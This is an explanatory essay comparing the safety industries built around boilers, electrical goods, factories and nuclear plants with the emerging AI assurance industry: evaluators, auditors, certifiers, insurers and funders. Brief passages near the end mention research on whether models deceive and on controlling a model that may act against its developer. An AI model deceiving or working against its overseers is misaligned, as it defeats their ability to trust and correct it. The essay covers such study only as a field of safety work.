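# How safety industries form around dangerous technologies, and how one is forming around AI

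## What is a safety industry, and what does it sell?

A safety industry is the group of organisations that earn their living by reducing, measuring, certifying or insuring the dangers of a technology that others make. One formed around steam boilers in the nineteenth century, others formed later around electrical goods and nuclear power stations, and one is now forming around artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build a dangerous technology usually do safety work too, but the term excludes their staff. The industry consists of independent profit-making firms, charities and, at its edge, government laboratories. The products they sell range from metal valves to signed opinions.

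Boiler inspection and insurance is a simple example of such an industry. In the 1860s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States about once every four days, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2023). A club of business and civic leaders in Hartford, Connecticut, reasoned that better materials and design, along with regular inspection, would prevent explosions. In 1866 its members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which now also sells insurance against AI risks.

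### The trades

The most tangible thing a safety industry sells is a mitigation, a product or practice that reduces a danger. A boiler's safety valve, for example, releases steam before the pressure can burst the shell. Similarly, a filter on a chatbot's output scans each answer and blocks those that contain, say, instructions for making a nerve agent.

Other firms measure the danger. In AI this work is called evaluation, which means testing what a system can do or tends to do. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, did similar work on boilers when it ran experiments on the causes of explosions for the US Treasury, which it began to publish in 1836. Among today's AI evaluators, Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive and SecureBio on biological risks (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). AI evaluators' main customers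 are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Somebody must still judge the test results, just as somebody must decide whether an ordinary product meets its requirements after a laboratory has produced the data (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST).

An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a verdict. A boiler auditor might compare a factory's log of pressure tests and repairs with the written rules for its boiler house. For AI, a New York City law of 2021 requires audits of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law is too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. An auditor can therefore do the job faithfully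 without reducing the danger. Audits can also cover more than a product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to examine information security, internal use of unreleased models and how managers make safety decisions, because a sound test of one component can mislead people about the whole company.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, company or person meets a standard. A boiler certificate, for example, states that the boiler meets a written specification. According to HSB's *The Company*, the firm's own "Hartford Standards" quickly became such specifications. An AI company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's management system, not the behaviour of any particular model. Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, which is official recognition that a certifier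 or auditor is competent and impartial. When the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) was published, Britain's national accreditation service was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

Insurance pays for the harm that remains. According to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the company's founders combined insurance with inspection because they thought a policy would encourage owners to have their boilers inspected. They also thought it would guarantee the quality of the inspection, since a careless inspector would cost the insurer money. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) describes a boiler insurer with 2,500 boilers in its care that learned of slight damage to one in Providence, sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair. In March 2026 HSB introduced a policy that protects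 small and medium-sized businesses against lawsuits over their use of AI, but the announcement doesn't mention inspecting the AI. The policy would apply, for instance, if somebody slipped on water that an AI-controlled air-conditioning system had left on a floor.

The last trade is compliance software, which keeps the records a company needs to show it has followed a rule. A factory can buy a program that tracks when each boiler is due for inspection and stores the certificates. A company that uses AI can buy a governance tool that lists its AI systems and scores them for bias or other risks. The British roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of these tools may use measures that could themselves lead to harm. Software that makes records easier to produce also makes symbolic compliance easier, in which a company adopts policies, offices and documents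 that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct the rule addresses.

People in the field use "assurance" to mean work that gives others justified confidence in a claim, including evaluation, audit and certification, but usage has not settled. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2026) and the UK government define AI assurance broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI is, while Kim and Lai's *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes assurance from audit.

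### Why buyers need a checker

A buyer can see a boiler's size and price but not the flaws in its plates. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how such ignorance affects a market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The same argument applies to safety, as an example with invented figures for boilers illustrates.

| | Safe boiler | Unsafe boiler |
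|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $900 | $500 |
| Worth to a buyer who knows which it is | $1,000 | $600 |

Suppose half the boilers on sale are safe and buyers cannot tell which. A buyer will then pay at most $800, the average worth of a boiler. A safe boiler costs $900 to build, so the careful makers leave. Once buyers realise that only unsafe boilers remain, the price settles between $500 and $600. Each safe boiler was worth $100 more to a buyer than it cost to build, and that gain is lost. Careful makers could have stayed in business only if at least three in four boilers had been safe, which would have raised the average worth to at least $900.

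In Akerlof's own version, which is harsher, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only three quarters of *p*. Buyers therefore won't pay *p*, and no car sells at any price, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

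A trusted checker can undo the damage. If an inspector charges $40 to examine a boiler and certifies it if it is safe, the careful maker spends $940, sells for up to $1,000 and stays in business. But the checker could charge more for a false certificate than for a true one. A careful maker would pay at most $100 for a true certificate. A careless maker clears at most $100 on a boiler that buyers know to be unsafe but could clear $500 by passing it off as safe, so it would pay up to $400 for a false certificate. Only the wish to keep its good name, or the fear of punishment, keeps the checker from selling one.

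Akerlof listed certificates, along with guarantees, brand names and professional licensing, among the institutions that counter this kind of ignorance. He also warned that such institutions tend to be large and can therefore concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

Brundage and colleagues apply the argument to frontier AI. They write that a responsible developer spends more on safety, while a less cautious one can make similar claims and spend less. This follows from the theory rather than from data on AI sales, but its main premise is plausible because customers see little of how a developer tests and guards its models.

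In Akerlof's used-car story, the buyer bears the harm of a bad purchase, but a dangerous technology can also harm people who had no part in the sale. A boiler can kill such people, as when the steamboat Sultana was lost in 1865 with more than 1,800 lives. An owner who knows a boiler is unsafe may still prefer it if the harm would fall mostly on passengers or neighbours. Likewise, a bank that buys a chatbot has a strong reason to care whether it misleads the bank's customers, but much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger write a computer virus. Certificates help buyers who want safety, but they protect bystanders only where a law, a lawsuit or an insurer gives the buyer a reason to care about bystanders' safety.

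### Why safety is hard to sell honestly

Checking has its own lemons problem, because the quality of a check is as hard to see as the flaw in the boiler. The benefit of a check is an accident that does not happen. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the customer cannot judge it even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repair work as a typical case. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up but may start to hurt later, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something. Similarly, neither an explosion nor a year without one proves how careful a boiler inspector was.

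A single customer can learn little about how careful an inspector is. In another invented example, a boiler has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year under a careless inspector and a 1 in 1,000 chance under a careful one. After ten years, about 90 per cent of the careless inspector's customers will have had no explosion, against 99 per cent of the careful inspector's, so most customers of both will be satisfied. An insurer with 2,500 boilers would expect 25 explosions a year under careless inspection and two or three under careful inspection, so it would notice the difference within a year. Nobody can yet use this method to grade those who check AI for the gravest dangers, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and the disasters people fear most have not occurred.

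*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) classifies the ways an expert can exploit a customer's ignorance, and each has a counterpart in safety work. A safety firm undertreats when its inspection is too shallow to find a crack. It overtreats when it sells a costly safeguard where a cheap one would have dealt with the danger, so it can gain by exaggerating a threat as well as by overlooking one. It overcharges when it bills for a month of testing after doing a week of it. These worries have some basis in other trades. The paper cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families, who can better judge whether they need surgery.

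In their model, competition alone can keep experts honest, but only under conditions that safety work often fails to meet. One condition is that customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable if the treatment proves too weak. A motorist can ask the mechanic to hand over the replaced part, but the public can seldom check an AI evaluation in a similar way, because developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts and the published reports often omit important details of method. Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale, as many countries do when they keep doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. Without that separation, a firm that tests a chatbot for weaknesses and also sells the filter that fixes them has an incentive to report weaknesses that call for its filter.

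### Who does the checking

So it matters who does the checking. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* gives the standard terms. The first party is the supplier, such as a boiler works that tests its own boilers or an AI company that publishes its own test results. The second party is the customer, such as a railway that sends an engineer to the works or a hospital that tries out a model before adopting it. A third party is neither and, by NIST's definition, has no stake in their dealings. Governments also check when they enforce their own rules.

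First parties know the most about a product but also have the most reason to rate it favorably. Outsiders are more credible, but they often have too little access. Most outside evaluators of AI can only send questions to a model and read its answers; they can't see its inner workings or the company's records. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration is normally enough when a faulty product would do little harm, or when penalties are adequate and the authorities can take faulty goods off the market. Some AI models fit these conditions poorly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall them.

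Two arrangements now under discussion are meant to give outsiders more authority or more access. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to check AI developers against safety standards. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee, but answers to an outside organisation.

### Who pays

A third-party assessor has only a few possible sources of money. The company being assessed can pay, but in a client-paid audit it also chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a motive to please it. Customers can pay, individually or by pooling their money, because they want to know what they are buying. An insurer can pay out of its premiums, as Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) did for boiler inspection. Donors can also pay. AI assessors currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and fees from AI companies,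 according to Brundage and colleagues.

The state can also pay, as the US Treasury did for the Franklin Institute's experiments. Public money suits knowledge that everyone can use but that is hard to sell. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions on American river steamboats, concludes that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal regulation.

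In a mixed arrangement, a government or trade body could collect a levy from every AI developer and hire the auditors itself, so that the industry pays but no company picks its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because researchers have tested few of the alternatives. Changing who pays would not remove every pressure on evaluators, since even one funded by donations needs a developer's permission to examine unreleased models. Over time, an evaluator may come to serve the interests of the companies it checks, which political scientists call capture.

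### How the two industries depend on each other

A technology creates work for its safety industry. HSB would have had nothing to inspect without boilers. The British government forecasts rapid growth for AI assurance firms on the assumption that barriers to AI adoption come down.

The technology also depends on the safety industry, which helps make it acceptable. The British government supports assurance partly because it expects greater confidence in AI to increase its use. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to persuade hesitant businesses and public agencies to adopt AI. This confidence does good if the checking is sound, but poor checking leads people to accept dangers they would otherwise have refused. A safety industry's effect on total harm therefore depends on both how much safer it makes each use and how much it increases use.

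## How did safety industries form around earlier technologies?

Steam boilers best show how a safety industry starts, because France, Britain and the United States used similar boilers but put different people in charge of inspecting them. Electricity, factory work and nuclear power came later, and a different party paid for the accidents in each.

### Boilers in France and Britain

France wrote safety rules before a boiler had exploded there. High-pressure steam engines arrived from Britain after the Napoleonic wars, and in 1823 the interior minister, who had heard of explosions in England and the United States, banned them near homes. Manufacturers objected that the ban shut them out of the cities. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes the compromise that followed. A commission that included the scientists Laplace and Ampère proposed to allow the engines if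 each boiler had a safety valve that workers could not reach and two plates of an alloy that would melt if the boiler grew too hot. In 1828 a government circular added a formula for the boiler's walls:

*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the highest working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick. The state required a wide margin, a safety factor of ten, because it expected boilers to wear and planned to inspect them only rarely. A mining engineer in each of France's 90 or so departments stamped the valves and plates and made one inspection a year.

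France had only about two hundred steam engines at the time, so new rules affected few people. Britain already had thousands of boilers in 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to regulate those on steamboats. British owners argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that factory owners already had the strongest motive to prevent explosions because their own factories would be wrecked. But by the 1850s several dozen boilers were exploding each year, and newspapers called on the government to step in.

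A group of Manchester manufacturers led by the engineer William Fairbairn founded the Manchester Steam Users Association in 1854 to keep the government out of boiler safety. A qualified engineer visited each member five times a year and gave advice on saving coal. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought owners sure of compensation would take less care. Few owners joined, and the association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its care throughout the 1860s. In 1859 its chief engineer left to found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. By 1865 the new company covered more than 10,000 boilers and had competitors.

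The insurer dealt with Fairbairn's worry by continuing to inspect boilers. It charged a pound a year for each boiler, and spent 17 shillings of that on inspection and only 3 on insurance. Its inspectors came five times a year and went inside the boiler on one of those visits. They recorded how far corrosion had advanced and proposed repairs. The French mining engineer came once a year, stayed outside the boiler and mostly checked that the required devices were in place.

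In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both countries, but the rate was about 2 in 10,000 for British boilers that insurers inspected. Inspection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, and insurers could refuse boilers in bad condition. The British rates also rest on insurers' estimates, because nobody took a census of boilers there. The timing is better evidence that inspection helped, since explosions and deaths in Britain fell in the 1870s as inspection spread, even though the number of boilers kept growing.

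The inspectors' interests also affected whom they blamed for explosions. British insurers wanted owners as customers, so they urged legislators to hold owners responsible. French engineers tended to blame workers, because a neglected boiler in their district reflected badly on their inspections.

France eventually adopted the British arrangement. A decree of 1865 dropped the thickness rule and the annual state inspection. An 1880 decree required a yearly inspection inside and out but did not specify who should make it. Owners' associations modelled on Manchester's began doing these inspections, and by the early twentieth century they covered about 30 per cent of France's 100,000 boilers.

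### The American steamboat laws

The first US federal safety law covered steamboats, and it left inspectors dependent on the owners whose boats they inspected. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, which required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A local federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. The Act did not specify what inspectors had to test or how strong a boiler had to be.

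According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the $5 fee was the inspector's only income from the system, and inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. An inspector who failed many boilers could expect fewer requests for inspections. The Act also presumed that an owner whose boiler exploded had been negligent, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

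Seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before August 1852, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The U.S. Congress then rewrote the inspection system. Owners still paid for inspections, at $20 to $35 a year depending on the size of the vessel, but the money went through the customs collector to the Treasury, which paid inspectors fixed salaries. These ranged from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. One who knowingly signed a false certificate faced a fine of up to $500, six months in prison or both.

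The new law also required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and, for the high-pressure type, pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits under this test instead of exploding.

*Bursting Boilers* reports that explosions on the western rivers fell from an average of about 23 per billion person-miles in 1833–37 to 9 in 1847–51 and 2.3 in 1853–60. Its regressions detect no effect from the 1838 law but a clear one from the 1852 law. Travel was already getting safer before 1852, as builders improved their boilers and fitted pumps that kept the water topped up while a boat was docked. The study therefore projects the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law.

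| Year | Explosions per billion person-miles, projected without the 1852 law | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| 1856 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 1860 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

By these figures, the law prevented many explosions in its first years, but the boats would have become nearly as safe some years later without it. The projection cannot isolate the effect of paying inspectors a salary, because Congress also changed the test and the penalties and began licensing engineers at the same time. The study particularly credits the water-pressure test.

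Salaried inspectors did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster of 1865. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, recounts that a boilermaker at first refused to patch the boat's boiler without more extensive repairs, then gave in to the crew. The boat left with more than 2,400 people aboard, far above its limit. The note attributes the disaster to corruption and fragmented enforcement, since local officials still ran the inspections. In 1871 Congress placed the inspections under a national service. A later code, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, set the salary of the service's head at $3,500 a year. Congress also made it manslaughter, punishable by up to ten years' hard labour, for an inspector to cause a death through fraud or misconduct.

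### Hartford and the boiler code

These laws did not cover boilers on land, where Hartford Steam Boiler had no competitors from 1866 until 1883. In one February of the company's early years, its inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, going inside 84 and testing 18 under pressure, according to Scientific American. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch's paper for the trade's fiftieth anniversary, puts the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. By the figures Fitch reprints, inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous, including 453 overloaded safety valves. Insurers had a commercial reason to publish long lists of defects, but it is hard to believe that none of these defects would have led to an explosion.

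American boilers nevertheless remained far more dangerous than European ones. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Insured British boilers may have been safer than French ones, even though British and French boilers overall exploded about equally often. Insurers covered only about half of Britain's boilers in the 1880s. If insured boilers were still exploding at a rate of 2 per 10,000, the uninsured half must have been exploding at a rate of nearly 8 per 10,000, well above the French average.

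In the United States, the gaps in boiler inspection were mainly rural. An article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 157 boiler explosions in American cities and towns from 1886 to 1896 and 1,985 in rural areas, where farms and sawmills ran cheap boilers with little supervision. The insurer Hartford could inspect only the boilers whose owners bought a policy. Bills to require inspection failed because legislators feared hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers, and the fiercest opposition came from the owners who most needed inspection.

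In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded by writing its own boiler rules in 1907. Other states began writing different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to draft a single code and issued it in the winter of 1914–15. The code specified materials, thicknesses, joints and tests. States and cities gradually wrote it into law, and many let insurance company inspectors do the legally required inspections, so insurers did much of the checking.

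### Electricity

Fire insurers bore the losses from electrical fires because they already insured the buildings. The organisers of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair ran miles of wiring through buildings of plaster and jute, and insurers considered refusing to cover the site. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for fire insurers in Boston. Underwriters Laboratories' company history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), credits his inspections with helping to persuade the insurers to cover the fair.

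Merrill had already asked his Boston employers to support a laboratory that would test electrical goods before they went on sale, but they had turned him down. In Chicago, fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers agreed to back one. It opened in 1894 in a room above a fire patrol station and later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its first report was on an asbestos paper sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. Merrill found that it was fireproof but did not insulate. Fire tests like this helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Insurers had set up the laboratory to prevent fires, so it had no reason to look for lung disease, and people learned only later that breathing asbestos dust could kill.

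In 1895 Merrill's small team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. But engineers could learn little from a sample about the next thousand items off the production line, so from 1906 UL sold labels for individual products. A manufacturer submitted samples, UL's engineers tried to make them fail, and a council of outside experts reviewed the findings. If the product passed, an inspector with a written checklist visited the factory to see whether the goods leaving it matched the samples. About half of the products failed on the first attempt. UL took pride in refusing to consult for manufacturers whose products had failed, which kept it from profiting twice from the same defect.

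The UL label gained its influence in stages. UL sent its favourable reports to insurers, who used them when judging a building's risk. The National Fire Protection Association, whose president from 1910 was Merrill, wrote UL's results into its codes. Cities then adopted the association's electrical code as law, and their inspectors came to treat the label as proof that a fitting was acceptable. Unlabelled goods became hard to install or insure, so shops had little reason to stock them. Federal workplace rules now require a recognised laboratory's approval for much electrical equipment, but no general federal law requires the UL label on household appliances such as toasters.

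In 1917, UL separated financially from the insurers' national board and began to fund itself through manufacturers' fees. Manufacturers paid for testing whether or not their products passed, so the testing fee gave UL no reason to favor approval. But approved products also needed labels and factory visits, which gave UL some financial interest in approving them.

Between 1915 and 1923, UL's output rose from 50 million labels a year to 50 million a month. That growth shows that sellers found the label useful, but not how many fires it prevented. Americans still lost nearly $500 million of property to fire in 1921, though bad appliances were only one of many causes. Particular products provide better evidence. In 1903, a short-circuiting stage light set fire to a curtain at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre. Staff fought the flames with tubes of baking soda sold as fire extinguishers, and 602 people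 died. UL later set standards for extinguishers that those tubes would not have met.

### Factory work

People died in factory accidents for decades before anyone made a living from preventing them. The reformer Crystal Eastman counted 526 deaths from work accidents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, in the year from July 1906. Of these, 195 were in steel mills, where cranes killed 42 people, the mills' railways 31 and explosions of hot metal 22. Employers commonly blamed such deaths on carelessness, and the law gave them little reason to look for other causes.

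Before workers' compensation, an injured worker could sue, but the employer could argue that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had accepted the danger by taking the job. Under workers' compensation, the employer paid a fixed sum for each kind of injury regardless of fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue for more. Germany introduced such a system in 1884 and Britain in 1897, and most American states followed in the 1910s. The cost of a worker's death to an American employer rose from a few hundred dollars to a few thousand.

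Raising the cost of a worker's death to employers created work for engineers. Suppose an unguarded machine kills one worker every twenty years and a guard costs $100 a year. If each death costs the employer $300, deaths cost an average of $15 a year and the guard is a poor investment. At $3,000 a death, the average is $150 a year and the guard pays for itself.

Companies therefore set up safety departments. Their engineers enclosed gears and belts, and designed locks that kept a machine from starting while its guard was off. Toolmakers began building in these features once large customers asked for them. Insurers, who now paid for many of the injuries, inspected factories and gave discounts for specific precautions. This worked badly for small firms at first, because an insurer often charged every firm in a trade the same premium, so a small workshop saved nothing by being careful. Insurers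 later tied premiums partly to each employer's own record.

The death rate in the American iron and steel industry fell 88 per cent, from about 220 per 100,000 full-time workers in 1907 to 26.3 in 2019. Most of the technology changed over that century, so the fall is weak evidence of what compensation laws achieved. The period from 1907 to 1939 is more informative. Injuries in steel fell from 80.8 to 9.7 per million hours worked, though other things changed in those years too. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had caught workers' arms and clothes. Workers also changed jobs less often, which matters because at one steel company people in their first month had accidents at twelve times the average rate. Some large firms, including US Steel, started safety programmes before the compensation laws, partly to avoid bad publicity.

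The historian Mark Aldrich tried to separate these causes across American industry. After allowing for lower turnover and shorter hours, he estimates that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half in total. Compensation laws can't be credited with all of that reduction, because they were only one of the reasons companies invested in safety.

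### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry built its own inspectorate after one accident that caused no immediate deaths. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake when a similar valve stuck open in September 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the earlier incident.

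A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the nuclear power industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. The electricity companies had a strong motive to agree. Federal law limited what an operator would owe the public after an accident, but the political reaction to a second meltdown at any company's plant might have closed every plant in the country. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

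The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The teams include engineers and managers on loan from other companies that run reactors. They watch control room and maintenance crews, interview staff and compare what they find with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has presented them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face executives whose own plants he was putting at risk. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. All the companies fund INPO through dues, and none can choose a more lenient inspector.

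Pressure from colleagues had limits, and INPO had far more influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the federal regulator closed it. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result. In March 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that management was at fault, and the top executives soon left.

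American reactors ran much more reliably in the following decades. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002. INPO probably contributed, since unplanned shutdowns often start with the sloppy operation its teams look for. But the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and companies that specialised in running reactors bought many of the plants. Reliability is also an imperfect sign of safety, because a company can raise output by putting off an inspection.

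In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and others of its type to look for cracks in the nozzles on top of their reactor vessels. The commission's staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for the inspection by the end of the year, but the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded them to let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found a cavity in the vessel's lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

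The corrosion had been growing for years. Plant staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000 and had not removed them all. INPO's teams visited during that time and NRC inspectors worked at the site every day, but neither group made the staff clean the lid completely and look underneath. The NRC's own inspector general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to wait.

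### Does one sequence fit all four cases?

The cases suggest a sequence: accidents become visible, someone who bears the losses wants fewer accidents, experts agree on a standard that an inspector can check, and a sanction makes people meet it. The table compares this sequence with what happened.

| Case | Visible accidents | Who bore the loss | Standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French boilers | Only abroad in 1823 | Owners, workers and neighbours | Thickness formula | State could refuse its stamp |
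| British boilers | Dozens a year by the 1850s | Insurers, from 1859 | Inspector's judgement | Dearer insurance or none |
| US steamboats | Hundreds of deaths | Mostly passengers | Water-pressure test, from 1852 | Loss of licence |
| Electrical goods | Fires | Fire insurers | UL's tests | No label, so hard to install or insure |
| Factories | 526 deaths in one county in a year | Employers, under compensation laws | Injury rates | Compensation costs and premiums |
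| Nuclear plants | One meltdown | Every nuclear company | Colleagues' judgement | Shame, premiums and the NRC |

Few of these cases follow that order. France set a standard before it had an accident, in response to news of explosions abroad. At the Chicago fair, insurers first threatened to refuse cover, and UL's tests and labels followed. In factories, accidents were visible for decades, but no safety industry formed until a law moved their cost to employers.

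The step about losses is the most useful if it covers more than compensation. Passengers bore the worst losses from steamboat explosions but had no power over the boilers, so Congress had to act for them. INPO's founders feared losing their whole industry, which no insurance policy could have replaced. British boiler insurers had no losses to reduce at the start. Fairbairn's association had shown that few boiler owners would pay for inspection alone, and the insurers chose to take on losses because they saw that owners would pay for inspection and insurance together.

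A measurable standard mattered most where inspectors had reasons to be lenient. The 1838 steamboat law relied entirely on the judgement of inspectors paid by the boat owners, and it had no detectable effect. British boiler insurers also relied on judgement, but a careless inspection cost them money. INPO shows that judgement can work among people who know the job, although at Davis-Besse it missed a hole in a reactor. France had the most exact standard, but boilers met it without anyone inspecting them internally.

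Sanctions came from whoever controlled something the owner needed, such as a licence, an insurance policy or a place in the building code. Some trades went a long time without an effective sanction. American accountants audited public companies for decades before a public body took over their supervision. The sequence is also drawn from technologies that did develop a safety industry, so each step looks more reliable than it is. American farm boilers are a counterexample. They exploded nearly two thousand times in eleven years, and Hartford was ready to inspect and insure them, but their owners did not want to pay and had enough influence to stop legislatures from requiring it.

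## How did an AI safety industry form, and how big is it?

Donors paid for the first organisations that worked on AI safety, because AI had not yet caused losses that an owner or an insurer would pay to avoid. Later, bias auditors emerged from research on discrimination, security start-ups emerged from the computer security trade, and governments set up institutes because ministers became worried after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. These groups had different customers and mostly worked separately until about 2025.

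### Research groups and company safety teams

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dates from 2000 and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. Both studied what might go wrong if machines became more capable than people. They gave their research away and were funded by donations and grants.

The field stayed small until a large donor began funding it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. It has supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and recruiting new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected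 to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

The largest of these grants, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Redwood Research, which works on how a company can safely use a model that may be acting against it, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because it thinks AI could transform the economy within a few years. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money.

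Meanwhile, AI companies were building their own safety teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them by 2017, and in 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. These teams test and adjust their employer's models and don't sell anything, so they fall outside the safety industry as defined here, but many of the industry's founders and senior staff learned the work in them.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 40 people work full-time in technical AI safety roles at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Readers found the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind surprisingly low, and the author agreed that they might be. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a group working on how to control very capable AI, but it disbanded the group less than a year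 later.

### Bias auditors, certifiers and consultancies

Bias auditing began with harms that researchers could already measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Small firms began to sell similar tests to employers, lenders and the software companies that supply them. Some clients buy an audit because a law such as New York City's requires one, and others because they fear a lawsuit or bad publicity.

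Older testing and certification bodies sell to many of the same clients. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, examines a client's algorithms, models and data to verify that an AI system performs as intended. It measures bias using an international standard so that a second tester could repeat the process. Compliance-software firms sell subscriptions to the people who must document this work. Consultancies and accountants sell advice and testing, usually to existing clients.

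The American defence and technology contractor Booz Allen is one of the consultancies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi, for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for instance, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary from one prompt to the next. Booz Allen stands to gain from this criticism, but the criticism fairly describes tests that developers designed to advertise new models.

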